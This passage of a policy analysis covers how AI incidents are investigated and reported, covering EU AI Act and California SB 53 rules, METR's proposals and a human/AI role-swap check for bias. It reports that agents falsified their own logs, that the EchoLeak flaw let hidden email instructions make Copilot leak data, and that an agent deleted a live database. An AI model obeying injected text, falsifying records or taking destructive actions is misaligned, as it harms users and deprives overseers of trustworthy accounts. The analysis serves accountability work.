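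How long a company keeps these records affects which contributors an investigator can find. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for policy violations. They recommend a similar initial period that companies can extend. But the engineer had granted the key several months before the loss. If the company kept its access records for only 30 days, an investigator could find the delete command but no record of the decision to grant the key.

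Ezell and colleagues illustrate the framework with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Public information suggested contributors in all three groups, but did not show whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Investigators would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to tell, and even that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. This single example shows how to use the framework, but does not test whether it helps reviewers agree or find more causes.

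Logs also need protection from the agents they describe, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records. METR recommended in October 2026 that companies treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security.

### Reporting rules in Europe and California

How a law words causation affects which incidents companies must report. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. Sidhu and colleagues explain that these include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because an indirect contribution is enough, a company cannot avoid the definition just by naming an employee as the main cause.

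Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident and, before telling the authorities, must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This safeguard is useful because urgent repairs can destroy evidence. For example, OpenAI's repairs erased the agents' first message board.

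*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so companies will probably have few incidents to report under Article 73 before those dates.

Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. A draft of the code of practice for these providers called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis". Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to use. Two companies could therefore both comply while using different rules to select a cause.

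California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has a narrower definition. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that "results in" death or injury
- harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk
- loss of control "causing" death or injury
- deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit it

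Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

The word "causing" in California's reporting requirement leaves room for causal selection. Suppose a person is injured, and the injury required both a model escaping its developer's control and an employee ignoring an alert. Under the but-for test, the loss of control was a cause, so the developer must report the incident. A developer that treated the employee's mistake as the only cause might wrongly conclude that it had nothing to report. California requires only basic information in the report, such as the date, a short description and why the incident qualifies, and no analysis of causes.

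Most of these triggers depend on how much harm occurred, which builds something like outcome bias into the record. If a backup made an agent's mistake harmless, the mistake would not be reported to a regulator. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The deception clause is an exception to the dependence on harm because it can apply before anyone is harmed. It may also be the only part of California's definition that could have covered the attack on Hugging Face, though the exclusion for tests would have made even that debatable.

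### Proposals for outside investigations

On 28 July 2026, before its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR called for AI companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or reviewing them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these investigations should establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They should also examine root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address it.

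METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also test a suspected cause directly by removing parts of that data and retraining a model to see whether its behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR published a six-day investigation a month later, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded many of the questions about root causes.

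Those questions matter because the right repair depends on why an agent acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. A simple filter might stop an innocent mistake, but a model deliberately evading restrictions would find a way around it. Clearer database names should help if the agent in the data loss misread the name, but not if it knew the database was live and deleted it to finish the job.

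METR's list of questions would not by itself correct a tendency to focus on the agents. In the proposal, "root cause" mostly means the reason a model misbehaved, not everything that allowed the harm. Investigators could answer nearly all the questions and still say little about why managers had dismissed a warning. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urges Congress to take on this wider task by examining systemic failures with a view to regulation.

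In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling major claims. They also recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on one for aviation. As a precedent, they cite a project that pooled medical malpractice claims and helped sharply reduce deaths. That precedent supports collecting detailed records, but does not show that insurers select causes fairly. An insurer has a financial reason to look for a third party who should pay. The paper's lead author also works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

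### Swapping the human and AI roles

The experiments suggest one further check, though this is an inference and nobody has tested it on incident reviews. Investigators could swap the human and the AI in the account and see whether reviewers still name the same role as the cause. In the swapped version of the data loss, an engineer mistakes the live database for a test copy and deletes it, using a broad key that an AI system had granted some months earlier. The timing, the company's policy and the vendor's storage stay the same.

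Reviewers who blame whoever granted the key in the original and whoever issued the command in the swapped version have named the human both times, for different actions. This would be expected if reviewers resemble Carro and Lagnado's participants, who rated a human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role. If reviewers instead named the AI agent both times, they might be treating "AI error" as a sufficient explanation whatever the AI had done.

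A change in which role is named as the cause doesn't always reflect bias. For example, an engineer may have been able to call a colleague before deleting the database, while the agent had no way to ask anyone. The reviewer should then check that this difference is true of the agent involved and state it in the report. If the reviewer cannot point to any such difference, the report should not present either contributor as "the cause".

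Different people should read the two versions, and each version needs several readers, since a difference between two readers could be chance. The check will miss a bias toward naming whoever broke a rule, because reviewers with that bias will choose the same role in both versions, whether a human or an AI fills it. Removing the breach from one version would test for this bias, provided the breach made no difference to the harm.
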